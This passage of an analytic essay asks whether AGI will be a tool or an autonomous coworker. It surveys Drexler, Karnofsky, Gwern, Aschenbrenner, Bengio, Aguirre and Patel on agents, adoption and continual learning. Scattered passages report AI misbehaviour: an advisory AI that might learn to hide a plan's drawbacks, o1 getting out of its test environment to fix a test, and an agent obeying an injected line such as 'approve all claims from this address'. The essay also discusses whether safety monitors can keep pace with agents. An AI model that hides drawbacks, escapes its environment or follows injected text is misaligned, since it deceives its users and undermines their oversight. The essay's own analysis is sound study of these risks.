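But the argument has a gap that no fact about training can close, because a worker doesn't need goals of its own either. A bookkeeper may have no interest in bookkeeping and simply take her aims from the job. A scaffold can give a model its aims in the same way, by placing "keep this shop's accounts in order" at the top of every prompt and running the model once an hour. *Retiring “AGI”* is right that people write the agent loop and grant its permissions, but they may only have to do so once, and the system could then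 work for years. The fourth premise is that an AGI would wait for people to supply its goals, and in this case they would supply the goal on the first day. How well the system then does the job depends on its skill at turning a broad instruction into particular tasks, which developers can test and improve without giving it any desires.

### General ability from many separate services

An AGI need not be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task and returns a result. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this "comprehensive AI services". In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He avoided the usual term because people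 who hear "AGI" tend to imagine an agent.

In Drexler's account, the crucial service is the one that develops new services. AI developers already combine general-purpose components and training methods for a particular use, then train the result on suitable data. Drexler expected AI to automate more and more of these steps, while people moved from technical work towards describing what they want and judging the results. If a shipping company then needed software to predict port delays, the development service would build it. No single system would need to do everything, because the collection of services could produce whatever was missing. Drexler concludes that a single all-purpose agent would add little value, though agents would still exist as one class of product among many.

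Drexler supports this with a point about specialisation. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because designers who want the best performance at one task leave out whatever doesn't contribute to it. He expected competition to remove spare abilities from AI systems too, since they use computing power. A system can also know a great deal about the world without acting in it. A machine translator needs such knowledge to choose the right word, but its task ends when it delivers the translation.

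Drexler's report, which appeared before the rise of chatbots, predicted more specialisation than has occurred. He wrote that an efficient text-translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", but the systems people now use for translation can also plan a route, write a program and explain a lease. Developers found it worthwhile to train one broad model and use it for almost everything, because what it learns from one kind of text helps with others. Much of his account still holds, because someone can use a broad model as a limited service by giving it one task, the information for that task and a fixed amount of computing time. Every request to a chatbot works more or less like this.

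A harder problem is that somebody has to know which service to order. The bookshop owner can ask for a forecast of her cash in May, but only if it occurs to her that May might be difficult. A good bookkeeper would raise the matter without being asked, which is part of what the owner pays for. Likewise, an investor who just wants to make more money has no well-defined task to hand over. Drexler can answer that someone could build another service to spot problems and opportunities, but adding it makes the collection of services look more like a worker.

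### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapt Drexler's idea to current agents. They suggest that the first AGI may be a "patchwork", a group of agents that individually fall short of AGI but can together do any task that people routinely perform. They credit Drexler with the general idea and see their own contribution as working out what it means for safety.

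Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find market news and company filings. Another agent extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and a third writes and runs code to analyse the trend. The coordinator then combines the results. In the example, no agent could have produced the report alone. That is less convincing in 2026, when one model that can search and run code can do all four jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may be copies of a single model, in which case the patchwork divides the work without adding much new ability.

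Their economic argument doesn't depend on the example. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Developers would then focus on software that sends each task to a suitable agent, using common standards that let agents find one another and exchange work. AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and people would mostly coordinate and check the work. This prediction depends on specialists staying cheaper even after adding the cost of coordinating them and correcting their misunderstandings, which is not certain.

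A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise. Researchers can test a single system before its release, but they might not notice when a network of agents meets the same standard. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member can, across a wide enough range of subjects. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) draws the related conclusion that checking every agent separately does not establish that the whole network is safe.

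### Can a set of services act as one worker?

A patchwork may act as a coworker even if each part is a tool that does a limited job when something calls on it. Suppose the bookshop owner buys five services. One starts the accounts at the end of every month, one matches payments to invoices, one stores notes about earlier months, one looks for anything unusual, such as a missing rent entry, and one passes work between the others and e-mails people when information is missing. No single service is a bookkeeper, but together they start work without a request, keep a record of what happened in January and follow up a missing invoice, so the owner could reasonably say that she has a bookkeeper.

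Tomašev and colleagues give this possibility considerable weight. They compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can act as a unit and may have aims that differ from those of their members. They also consider a patchwork that includes people. If the AI agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow jobs, the whole group would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. People would then provide services to AI agents on request, rather than the other way around.

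Drexler denies that a system of services is equivalent to a single agent pursuing a single goal. Agents in a group can have conflicting aims, and nothing guarantees that the group as a whole will pursue anything consistently. But he also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need further study. The disagreement is easier to judge if one distinguishes firms from markets, both of which Tomašev and colleagues expect among AI agents. In a firm, someone or something sets an objective and directs the parts towards it, while participants in a market follow their own interests and prices coordinate them without a common plan. A patchwork of agents could fill a job if it were organised like a firm. If it were organised like a market, it could not be anyone's colleague, even though it would have abilities that no single agent has.

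Splitting an AGI into services therefore doesn't determine whether it is a tool or a coworker. The bookshop's five services would be ordinary tools if the owner started each one herself and passed the results between them. They become something like a coworker when software does this for her, and that software could be the simplest of the five services.

### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from what happens after developers have built a capable system. Their case does not depend on how it works inside, and it runs roughly as follows:

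1. An AI system affects the economy only as far as organisations adopt it.
2. Adoption takes decades, because organisations, workers and laws have to change.
3. Organisations have strong commercial reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and regulation can add to them.
4. So even a very capable AI can remain a tool under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor base the second premise on history. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread after the main technical advances, because someone had to develop useful products, train people to use them and reorganise the work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. As AI takes over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and people move to others that it can't yet do, so what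 counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing.

They also think that a system's general ability makes it easy to overlook how much work remains in each field. When they wrote in 2025, no company had released a useful agent for booking travel, although people find the task trivial. They thought o3 was good at writing text and code where mistakes do little harm, but unsuited to working independently where mistakes matter. They are therefore "extremely skeptical" of agents as drop-in replacements for employees. Each business would still have to test the system carefully and fit it into its own work.

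Most past technologies, though, could not help with their own adoption. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings themselves to benefit from electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI could read a firm's manuals, learn its software and help rearrange the work. If it were a drop-in remote worker, little would need rearranging, because firms already know how to give an employee an account and a manager. Past experience is therefore good evidence about how a tool would spread but weaker evidence about how a worker would, so using it to show that AGI will be a tool partly assumes the answer.

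Tomašev and colleagues leave the speed of adoption open for a similar reason. They note that new technologies often lower measured productivity at first, while firms pay to reorganise, and raise it only later. Agents will spread slowly if connecting them to a business remains expensive, but adoption could be very rapid if common standards reduce that cost to almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that technical connections are only one obstacle. A hospital that could connect an AI doctor in an afternoon would still need to know whether its diagnoses were right, who was liable for mistakes and whether the law allowed it to treat patients.

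Adoption could be slow on average but fast in a few places. The first AGI could be working as a colleague inside the company that developed it while most hospitals and law firms still used chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI might greatly speed up AI research, with some abrupt effects even if wider adoption is slow. Their argument is more useful for predicting what most people will encounter in the first years than for predicting what the technology will be capable of at the time.

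The third premise is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A bank has good reason to check an AI that approves mortgages, because a bad loan is expensive and regulators will ask about it. A shop owner has much less reason to check every e-mail an AI sends to suppliers, and checking takes up the time the AI was supposed to save. Many OpenClaw users already choose "allow always". Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case in which commercial incentives and regulation have restrained careless deployment. That caution delayed autonomy and made it safer, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

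Drexler argues more narrowly that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The stakes are higher than in tactical decisions, there is usually more time, and people can judge an AI's advice before they act on it. He sees strong reasons to hand over tactical control where speed decides the outcome, as in trading or combat. His claim about strategic decisions is plausible for a choice such as whether to open a second shop, though commercial pressure could still shift more decisions to AI than he expected.

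But an AGI would not be a tool just because humans decided the strategy. Most employees don't decide strategy either. They work under a manager, need approval for large payments and can lose their access if they misuse it. If an AI ran the shop's accounts, stock and correspondence on those terms, the owner would be in charge of it just as she is in charge of her staff.

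## Will developers keep AGI a tool or build it to work alone?

Before an organisation decides how far to trust an AI, a developer has to decide whether to build one that gives advice or one that acts. Holden Karnofsky thought AGI would give advice by default. Most of those who replied to him thought competition would push developers towards systems that act, and the products of the past two years mostly fit their prediction. Some researchers have since concluded that AGI will stay a tool only if people deliberately keep it one, and have proposed ways to do so.

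### Karnofsky's tool

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected an AGI to be vastly more intelligent than people and to pursue some goal, so it wanted to work out in advance how to give the AGI a harmless one. Karnofsky thought that even the best team would probably get the goal wrong, and that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

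His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no goal that it could advance by tricking her.

According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent takes the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can therefore choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" because nearly all existing software could run as one. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring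 possible actions before taking any.

But a lot of software acts without anyone approving each action. Engine software adjusts a car's fuel mixture without the driver's involvement, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could read their suggestions. People may think of software as something that makes suggestions because that is the kind of software they see.

Checking a suggestion is also harder when the tool is much more intelligent than its user. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that looks for ways to prevent human suffering and finds two, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone would reject the first plan, but the dangers of other plans may be much less obvious. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so a summary that a person can read must omit nearly all of it. If training rewarded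 an AI for plans that users accepted, the AI might learn to leave out the drawbacks.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan may be to stop using the AI as a tool. Suppose the bookshop owner asks for the cheapest way to keep her accounts in order. If the AI could do the work itself for a few pounds a month, an honest answer would be to let it. The AI could recommend this from an accurate list of costs, without any desire for power.

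In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to find out. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work from fixed data and recommend collecting more, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of recommendation once experience showed that the AI handled them well.

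Today's agents technically keep the separation that Karnofsky wanted, because the model only writes a tool call, and the scaffold could show that call to a person instead of running it. But an agent often has to act many times before it has an answer to display. To find out which supplier raised its prices most, it may open hundreds of invoices, and the owner won't want to approve each one. That is presumably why many OpenClaw users choose "allow always". Karnofsky suggested that people might eventually stop reviewing the AI's actions, but these users often stop before they have much evidence that it is safe.

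Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's theories about harmless goals, so security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was picturing a reckless programmer releasing a finished superintelligence. Companies have instead sold agents as ordinary products and gradually made them more independent, so there was no single launch that security measures could have stopped.

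### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2016) made a fuller case that people would not stick with tools. Gwern argued that a tool's owner can gain by turning it into an agent, because agents are worth more and become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from the time people take. If a person's part of a job takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes an hour: the AI works for 50 minutes, then a person checks the result for 10. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes ten and a half minutes, and the person's check takes up 95% of that time. Making the AI even faster can't bring the total below ten minutes, but dropping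 the check would cut it to thirty seconds.

The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by taking people out of the loop. In high-speed trading the gain is so large that hardly any firm could stay profitable with many people in the loop. But the losses can be large too. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, before staff could work out what was wrong.

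People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", each player is a person using a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so it is easy to see when the human stops helping. A shop manager may know that a supplier is in trouble because she met him at a trade fair, and no program will have that in its data.

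YouTube is a commercial example. Its recommendation software used to predict which video a user would watch next, until its developers used reinforcement learning to account for what happened after each recommendation. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the software could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube judged the improvement by its own measures, which users might not share.

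On intelligence, Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. A system that only predicts has to learn from whatever data people give it, while an agent can look for the data it needs. Suppose a bookshop's AI has to find the highest price customers will pay for a tote bag, somewhere below £10.24, and every customer has the same limit. If it learned from past sales at random prices, it would need on the order of a thousand examples to find the limit to the nearest penny. If it could set the price, it could start at £5.12 and halve the remaining range after each customer, and it would find the limit after ten customers. In simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). The gain is usually smaller in real problems, which are messier.

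AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, shows the same advantage in practice. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then try positions that never occur in human games.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent that gains nothing from acting can choose not to act, and is then a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. It also leaves out that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, which Gwern accepts. With a fixed budget, a developer might still get a more intelligent system by building a tool than by building an agent.

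Some of Gwern's "actions" are also very different from what a coworker does. One is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to give some words in its context more weight than others. Every chatbot uses attention but still responds only when prompted.

Later practice supports the economic argument more clearly than the one about intelligence. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenClaw had spread rapidly since its release the previous November, even though it acts on its own with access to a user's files and online services. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies build agents because their users want them. This commercial pressure has limits. ExxonMobil still used a capable agent rather than a chatbot, but deliberately gave it less permission than it could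 have used.

Gwern was partly right about intelligence. Developers gave today's models much of their ability by training them to predict a fixed collection of text, the kind of learning that the essay expected agents to outdo. Reinforcement learning then made the models much better at work in which they search, test and try again. Acting does improve their answers, but it helped most once they had already learned a great deal through prediction.

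*Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further, arguing that training for effectiveness tends to produce agents whether or not developers want them. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page describes such behaviour as taking initiative, but someone had given o1 the task, so the case is better evidence that a model will persist with a task than that it will find one for itself.

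A system only needs to act within a task to gain in intelligence. For example, o3 chooses its own searches when it answers a question, then stops. The intelligence argument therefore gives developers a reason to build agents, but not necessarily coworkers. The economic argument does favour coworkers, because it also takes a person time to notice that something needs doing and write a prompt for it.

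### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated when AI would change from a tool to a worker, mainly by extending past trends. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and thought that another jump of that size could produce AGI by about 2027. Axios warned readers that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection" (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

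He divided the progress into three sources: more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling". Unhobbling means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A good mathematician would look much worse if she had to blurt out the first answer that came to mind. Paper and an hour to think would not make her more talented, but they would make her far more useful. Aschenbrenner thought that the chatbots of 2024 lacked three things in particular:

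- **Onboarding.** A chatbot knows nothing about the firm it is helping. A new employee doesn't either, but she reads documents and talks to colleagues. Aschenbrenner expected long context windows to let a model take in the same material.
- **Time to think.** The models could reason usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes. A worker has to keep a project going for weeks, which includes making a plan, noticing mistakes and starting again.
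- **A computer.** A worker needs to use e-mail, a browser and the firm's other software, much as a person would.

With all three, a model could join a firm, exchange messages with colleagues and go away for several weeks to finish a project.

How quickly this can happen depends on how much unused ability models already have. In *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) doubted that unhobbling was the right way to think about scaffolds, and he was less confident than Aschenbrenner that the trends would continue or mean what Aschenbrenner thought they meant. Better software around a model should be enough to bring out an ability it already has, but developers have to train the model further to give it a new one, which may take longer and may not work. The accounting scaffold in *APEX-Accounting* barely raised scores, so models may not have had much hidden ability in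 bookkeeping. Tool use in o3 also came from further training, although Aschenbrenner would probably have counted it as unhobbling.

Developers have nevertheless worked on all three missing parts. OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, within months of the essay. The agents that companies sold in 2026 have their own computers. Onboarding is further behind. Today's agents can read a firm's documents, but *Agents of Chaos* found that they may still not know whose instructions to follow.

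Aschenbrenner expected models to outpace college graduates in 2025 or 2026. The leading models have done so in written exams, but it is less clear whether they have in jobs, since AI bookkeeping still needed substantial checking in mid-2026. He also thought it very plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. It is too early to judge either forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the essay, finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, because political decisions follow less predictable processes. If so, his forecasts are a better guide to whether companies could build a drop-in worker than to whether governments would let them.

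### Would a worker spread faster than a tool?

Aschenbrenner also argued that firms might adopt a drop-in worker faster than earlier tools. An insurer that wants to use a chatbot to process claims has to connect it to company records, redesign forms, decide which claims need a person and train staff, which might take two years. If a drop-in worker became available in the meantime, the insurer could take it on like a new employee and skip most of that work. AI might therefore add little to the economy for several years and then suddenly add a great deal. Slow adoption of chatbots would not be evidence against this argument, which assumes that chatbots are slow to adopt.

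The comparison with hiring a person is the weak point. An insurer that hires a claims handler can assume that a customer's letter won't change what she thinks her job is. An agent reads the letter in the same context window as its instructions, so it may follow a sentence such as "approve all claims from this address" as if it were an instruction. Krebs on Security says agents blur the line between "data and code" and between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". The insurer would have to restrict what the agent could see and do, and check whether the restrictions worked, which might mean redesigning its security even if it left its forms unchanged.

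OpenClaw's rapid spread partly supports Aschenbrenner. People adopted it without waiting for anyone to rebuild their software, because it used their existing files and accounts. But Krebs on Security attributes the growth to developers and IT workers, who can set up such a system themselves and are used to fixing what breaks. An insurer has more to lose if something breaks, because it answers to regulators and customers.

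Some readers of the essay objected to the idea of an AI worker itself. An AI laboratory that sets out to replace an employee will try to build in everything an employee has, including the freedom to decide what to do next, even where something simpler would serve customers better. Drexler's separate services might meet the same need with less risk. Firms that buy AI may also be wrong to look for a replacement employee. They created the role of claims handler because they needed people to process claims, and if they look for an AI to fill that role, they may never ask whether the claims still need processing that way.

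An AI laboratory could answer that it can make the most money by automating existing jobs. That is a good reason to build an AI worker first, but a weaker reason to make it as independent as possible, because firms don't give their current employees that much independence. Thinking of AI as a worker can also be useful, since people who think of it only as a tool may not notice how much it can do. The danger is that developers treat independence as a sign of progress and stop asking what it adds.

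### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist who helped pioneer modern neural networks, thinks the race to build agents is dangerous enough to justify a different kind of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the available data and estimate the probability of each, and its inference machine would use all the theories to answer questions.

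Suppose the bookshop owner asks whether she will run out of cash in May. The world model gives a 70% probability to the theory that a slump in sales was temporary and 30% to the theory that customers have moved online. The chance of running out is 10% under the first theory and 60% under the second, so the answer is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. A chatbot might reassure her based only on the more likely theory, but the Scientist AI would include both in the calculation.

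It would also treat what people write as evidence, not just as something to imitate. If a publisher e-mails that a delivery left on Monday, the system has to explain why the publisher wrote that. The delivery may have left then, or the publisher may be making excuses.

Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action and leaves a person to carry it out. A Scientist AI would look for the best action only if someone asked about actions. Bengio and colleagues want to train it so that it gains nothing from how people respond to its answers. They aim to avoid the incentive Genewein and colleagues describe, in which a predictor does better by making its readers more predictable.

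The competitive objection is that a firm that wants work done will buy an agent, not a system that estimates probabilities, so a laboratory that spends its money on a Scientist AI may fall behind. Bengio and colleagues reply in part that a Scientist AI could be valuable without acting, for example by proposing explanations and experiments to human researchers. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high.

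The guardrail is a good answer to Gwern's economic argument because an automatic check can be much faster than a human one, so a firm could keep most of an agent's speed. But an agent with a safety check could still be a coworker.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is a bigger problem for the proposal. A guardrail has to recognise harm in a very capable agent's plans, so it may need to be about as capable as the agent. If agents learn faster because they choose their own experiments, the Scientist AI could fall behind just when people need it most. It could recommend experiments, but it would then have to wait for people to run them. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, but only building such a system will show whether it can keep up with agents.

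Like other predictors, a Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the design alone would prevent this, so their proposal also requires rules about who may use such a system and for what.

### Aguirre's case for leaving something out

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wants such rules to cover all advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that people should not build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a system could replace people in most of their work, and people might be unable to control it.

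Systems without that combination could still be very powerful. A program can predict protein shapes better than any scientist but do nothing else. A driverless taxi works by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot can give expert answers on almost any subject but needs a person to prompt it. Aguirre calls such systems tools and thinks they could provide most of what people want from AGI, including new medicines and faster research.

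He proposes legal limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run one system. Developers would also face stricter safety requirements and greater legal liability as their systems came closer to combining all three properties. If a company had to pay for any harm its autonomous system caused, removing the person who checks the work might no longer save money.

The usual objection is that a country that accepted such limits would lose to one that didn't. Aguirre replies that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. The United States and China would each be endangered by their own AGI as well as the other's, so both have a reason to agree on limits. He also thinks an agreement could be enforced, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

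This reply depends on the claim that an AGI would be uncontrollable. A government that believed it could control its own AGI and doubted its rivals would hold back would still have a reason to race. Aguirre has to persuade governments of the danger before they see it for themselves, and companies that expect to profit from agents will tell them otherwise.

Autonomy is also easier to add later than intelligence or generality. A developer who has trained a general and highly intelligent chatbot has already done the expensive part, and someone else can supply software that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and starts it on a timer. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce than a ban on that software, but it also restricts intelligence and generality. A limit strict enough to stop anyone from building an autonomous AGI might also rule out the most capable tools that Aguirre wants people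 to have.

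## Can a system hold a job if it does not learn from doing it?

Even developers who want to build an AI worker may not be able to yet, because a generative model doesn't learn from its work the way an employee does. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer then freezes the weights and sells access to the model, so customers' conversations don't change them. If the bookshop owner corrects the same mistake on fifty evenings, the fifty-first conversation starts with the same model as the first. Any improvement must come from what the software puts in the context window. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

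### Patel's saxophone students

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show by tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and writing essays with him. These short, language-only jobs ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. The models couldn't do that, so he still hired people.

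His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. A deployed model loses whatever it picked up when the session ends.
3. Users can only write it better instructions, and instructions can't carry most of what people learn through practice.
4. So a model may do many of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job.

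Most of the dispute is about the third step. Patel supports it with an imaginary music lesson. A student tries the saxophone once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No matter how often the teacher improves the instructions, no beginner will be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them.

The comparison slightly understates what the models can do, because a model that reads a firm's notes has already been trained on more text about bookkeeping than any bookkeeper has read. It is less like a beginner than like an experienced saxophonist who sits in with an unfamiliar band for one night, using notes left by the previous night's player. She would probably play well, though not as well as a regular member. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for skills that are specific to one workplace and hard to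 put into words.

Patel (2025) gives a better example of such a skill in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point, because a person learns one laboratory's way of preparing slides on the job and then learns the next small task the same way, while an AI developer would have to build a separate training process for each.

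Patel also uses the argument to explain why large firms haven't rebuilt their work around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption mostly to organisations, but Patel thinks the models lack abilities that the work requires. He expected that if progress stopped in mid-2025, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices, and even odds that an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. So he expects AI to manage a week-long project several years before it can learn a job.

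In his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still treats continual learning as something to come and repeats his saxophone example. He doubts that an AI can do a whole job as competently as a person if it has to rely on text files between sessions.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the original essay that something other than a lack of learning usually holds models back. In mid-2025 they often failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much. For Patel's transcripts and clips, Greenblatt thought some simple extra training would probably be enough, and that no company had yet made it easy to use.

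### What Karpathy thought was missing

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* that nobody would yet hire an agent as an intern. He said continual learning was one of several things agents lacked, along with intelligence and skill at using a computer, and guessed that fixing all of them would take about a decade.

Karpathy compared the context window to working memory. The model can directly use whatever is in the window, while its knowledge from training is more like a person's hazy recollection of something they read a year ago. Language models read text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 stored about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token it read in training, whereas each token in the window takes up about 320 kilobytes, some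 35 million times as much.

Karpathy suggested that a person fills something like a context window during the day and that sleep then distils part of it into long-term memory. Language models have no such step. He imagined one in which a model would review what had happened, produce practice material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of extra weights for each user.

Two months later Karpathy reversed his view of agents, though not specifically of their memory. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80% to agents in December. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without asking. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October 2026 he thought the most advanced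 agents could finish in weeks some work that would have taken experienced professionals years.

This supports Greenblatt, because agents became far more useful to Karpathy without the sleep-like step he had described. But while the agents did much of his work, Karpathy still used his own knowledge of the job to direct them, make judgments and review the results.

### A zero for long-term memory

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Of the ten points available, four are for remembering associations, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Three are for remembering the gist of events and stories, such as what a colleague talked about yesterday, and three are for exact recall, such as an address mentioned that morning. Most employees would pass easily. A system with full marks would still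 not satisfy Patel, because it could remember all this and be no better at its work after six months.

Memory counts for only a tenth of the total, so a system can score well without any. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines scores so that a strength can't make up for a weakness. One such method is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. A system that got 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory would have an ordinary average of 90 but a geometric mean of 0. The geometric mean suits a job that requires every ability, but it is too harsh where a diary can make up for a poor memory.

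The score is also becoming outdated. In August 2026 the project's page gave results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but many agents now come with stored notes. Reynolds says models use long context windows and retrieved documents to "fake persistence". An employer has no reason to care whether the persistence is fake, as long as the agent records the February rent in the accounts.

### How much text is there in a job?

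The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context window. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

A model can learn a surprising amount from what is in its context window. Karpathy describes an experiment in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that all lay on one straight line, then gave it the first number of a new pair. The network worked out the second, although its weights hadn't changed. Patel noticed something similar when he wrote essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote them. The improvement was lost when the session ended, though it might have lasted if the context window had stayed open.

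The table below estimates roughly how long that window would need to be, assuming an office worker reads and writes 20,000 words a day and a token is three-quarters of a word. The last column is the number of tokens multiplied by Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token.

| Period | Words | Tokens | Computer memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20,000 | 27,000 | 9 gigabytes |
| One month (22 working days) | 440,000 | 590,000 | 190 gigabytes |
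| One year (250 working days) | 5 million | 6.7 million | 2.1 terabytes |

Google and OpenAI both sold models with context windows of about a million tokens in 2025, and Meta advertised ten million for its Llama 4 Scout. On this estimate, a million tokens would hold about seven and a half weeks of work, and ten million would hold a year and a half. That is a serious limit for a system in a permanent job, but much less so in a temporary one. A larger window would take longer to fill, but it would still fill eventually because the job keeps producing text.

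The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. It leaves out meetings, pictures and everything an agent reads while using software, such as hundreds of invoices opened to answer one question. But much of what an office worker reads is repetition that nobody needs to keep.

Even if all the text fits in the window, the model may not use it well. If the owner changed the rule for recording gift vouchers once in March and again in July, the window contains both instructions, and the model has to find the later one among millions of tokens and treat it as replacing the earlier one. Long windows are also expensive to run. Developers are reducing the cost with methods such as sparse attention, in which the model uses only part of the window to produce each new token, but it may then leave out text it needs.

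### Notes, retrieved files and stored skills

Most agents with a memory keep notes instead. At the end of a session, or when the context window fills up, the software has the model write a summary and loads it into the next session. Notes of 300 words a day come to about 100,000 tokens a year and fit easily in a large context window, but they keep only 1.5% of each day's 20,000 words.

The model has to choose that 1.5% before it knows what will matter. Patel had this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He and the agent worked out an improvement to some code, but the agent undid the change after the software summarised the session, because the summary left out the reason for it. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) compares such notes to the tattoos and Polaroids in the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories.

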